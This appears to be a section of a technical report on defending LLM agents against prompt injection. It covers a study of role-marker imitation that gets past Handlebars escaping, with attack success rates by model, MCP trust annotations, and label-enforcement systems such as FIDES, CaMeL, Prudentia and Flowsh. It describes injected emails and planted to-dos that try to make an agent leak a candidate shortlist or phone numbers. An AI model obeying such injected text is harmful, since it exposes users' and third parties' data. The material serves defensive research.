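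#### Why HTML escaping is not enough

Web developers have long protected pages by escaping inserted text, or replacing characters that have a special meaning with harmless codes. Some prompt libraries do the same. Handlebars, a widely used template language, escapes values in double braces but inserts values in triple braces unchanged. Because it was designed for web pages, it escapes the angle brackets used in HTML but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs that mark Markdown headings.

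Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether escaping untrusted text protects prompts. Each of 16 scenarios had a trusted instruction, a secret to protect and one slot for untrusted text, where the attacker could imitate role markers. Rashidi compared escaped and unescaped slots across four models, seven styles of prompt and two attack goals, and ran each combination three times. Including some runs without attacks, there were 5,760 trials.

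The effect is clearest in the results for GPT-4o mini, where an attack counted as successful if the model abandoned its task and printed a word the attacker had chosen.

| Style of imitated marker | Kinds of marker that survive escaping | ASR without escaping (%) | ASR with escaping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's name and a colon | 2 of 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | about 88 | about 88 |
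| Llama 2, square and angle brackets | 2 of 6 | 33 | 0 |
| Llama 3, angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56 | 12 |
| XML tags | 0 of 4 | 94 | 75 |

Escaping helped only where it altered the markers, and even then attacks with XML tags succeeded three-quarters of the time. Across all seven styles, escaping lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 54% for GPT-4o mini and from 96% to 94% for GPT-4.1 mini. No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without escaping.

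Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message, so even the developer's trusted instruction had the user role. The experiment therefore shows that escaping achieves little when message roles don't separate trusted text from untrusted text. Escaping can stop a text from imitating one kind of marker, but it cannot make the model treat a plainly worded request as data. It also changes the text, which is a nuisance if the assistant has to review a candidate's code.

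### Labels on tool results in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to services such as calendars and mailboxes. A mail service has more information than the agent about who sent a message, so it would be well placed to label the message. But MCP standardizes how agents and servers exchange messages, "not trust" (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*).

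As of March 2026, MCP had four optional hints about a tool's risk, according to a post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026). The hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. All four describe the tool rather than a particular result, so a mail tool gets the same outside-world hint whether it returns a note from the firm's partner or a message from a stranger.

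GitHub and OpenAI staff had drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, and a working group was considering whether to put annotations on results. According to MCP Blog (2026), the proposed labels would carry over during a session, so sensitivity could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no warning from any source would stay in force, and the list of sources would grow. This is close to Costa and colleagues' rule for combined text.

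A dishonest server could still mislabel its results. The protocol therefore requires client software to distrust hints unless they come from a server it trusts. A cautious client could accept the label "untrusted" from any server, because a false one causes only some inconvenience, and accept "trusted" only from servers that the firm has approved.

The project also stresses that annotations don't make a model resist injections. The software around the model can use them to tighten its rules. For example, once the agent has read outside text, the software can ask for approval before any email leaves the firm.

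### Enforcing labels outside the model

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, relies on such rules instead of the model's judgment. Code around each tool labels incoming data, field by field where necessary. A program tracks the labels through the conversation and checks every tool call before it runs. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model chose it without having read untrusted text. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents.

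Under these rules alone, an agent could do very little after reading one email from a stranger. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planning model, which chooses the actions. If the recruiter wants the thread summarized and sent to a partner, the planning model passes the variable to a second model, which has no tools. The second model's summary goes into another variable, which the planning model sends to the partner without ever seeing the stranger's request for the shortlist.

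For some tasks, the planner needs information from the text. FIDES can let the planner send the second model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether the thread suggests an interview date. A yes or no carries only one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so the firm may decide to let the planner act on it. The planner can also open the variable and read the full text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the program blocks later actions accordingly.

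CaMeL, an earlier system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), also separates a planner from a second model that reads untrusted text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planner look at a result and accept the restrictions that follow. Both systems guarantee that a tool call that violates the policy will not run without approval.

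#### What the guarantee covers

FIDES's guarantee holds no matter how an attacker words the injection, which no trained role has achieved. But it assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy, and that the labels and policies are correct. If the firm's engineers mark the wiki as trusted and a contractor plants an instruction there, FIDES will let the instruction through. Premise 6 therefore matters more when enforcement happens outside the model.

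The benchmark results avoid this problem because the attacks are known in advance. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. These labels are cautious, since if one attack uses an email body, every email body is marked untrusted. A real firm could not choose fields this way because it has no list of future attacks.

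The guarantee also doesn't cover everything an attacker might want. The stranger's message could make the second model write an empty or misleading summary, and the planner would send it. An observer might also learn something from the order of the agent's tool calls.

#### Costs in completed tasks and approvals

With GPT-4o, a fixed attack on AgentDojo produced 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none once the program enforced its policies. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES. After inspecting the discrepancies, Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the program had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only altered some text. The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

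| Agent, ordinary tasks completed (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's score on those tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Many banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The program blocks payments that result from an untrusted file, even when the user wanted them.

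Kolluri and colleagues argue that such systems shouldn't be judged by how many tasks they complete, because many real agents already stop to ask for approval before consequential actions. They instead counted how often each design would have to ask. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own system, Prudentia.

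Prudentia uses the same enforcement as FIDES, but it also gives the planner the labels and policies so the planner can avoid forbidden steps. It can also prompt the user to endorse a text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email contains ten to-dos, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

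Endorsing the recruiter's whole proposal file is convenient but risky. If someone has added a to-do to export the candidates' phone numbers, endorsing the file makes that line trusted too. The recruiter has to read the file carefully first, and people who approve things all day tend not to. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests.

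Flowsh extends this kind of enforcement to command lines, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It runs each command in isolation, records which files and websites the command uses, and holds back file changes until it has checked the labels. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 prompt injections succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

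#### What a trust role could add

A harness with such a system already has a label for every piece of text, so it could choose the model's role labels from the same records. If a summary combined a trusted request with a stranger's email, the harness would automatically put it under the untrusted-data role. It would do the same when it reopened a saved note. The developer would only have to specify the sources once, instead of choosing a role each time the code builds a prompt.

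The role would be most useful where the external rules allow the model to read hostile text. The second model in FIDES has to read the stranger's message to summarize it, and restricting its tools doesn't stop it from writing what the stranger wants. A model trained to treat that message as data would be more likely to produce an accurate summary. The same training would help the planner once it opens a variable, because it can still mislead the recruiter in a reply that needs no approval.

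A role could also help the agent finish its work. If an injection persuades the planner to attempt a forbidden payment, the program blocks the payment, but the planner may keep trying and never complete the recruiter's task. Prudentia's results suggest that a planner makes better choices when it knows the labels, although Kolluri and colleagues supplied the labels through instructions and examples rather than through a trained role.

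Enforcement should not depend on which label the model infers. If the planner treats the stranger's message as the recruiter's words, the program should still have it recorded as untrusted and should not send the shortlist.
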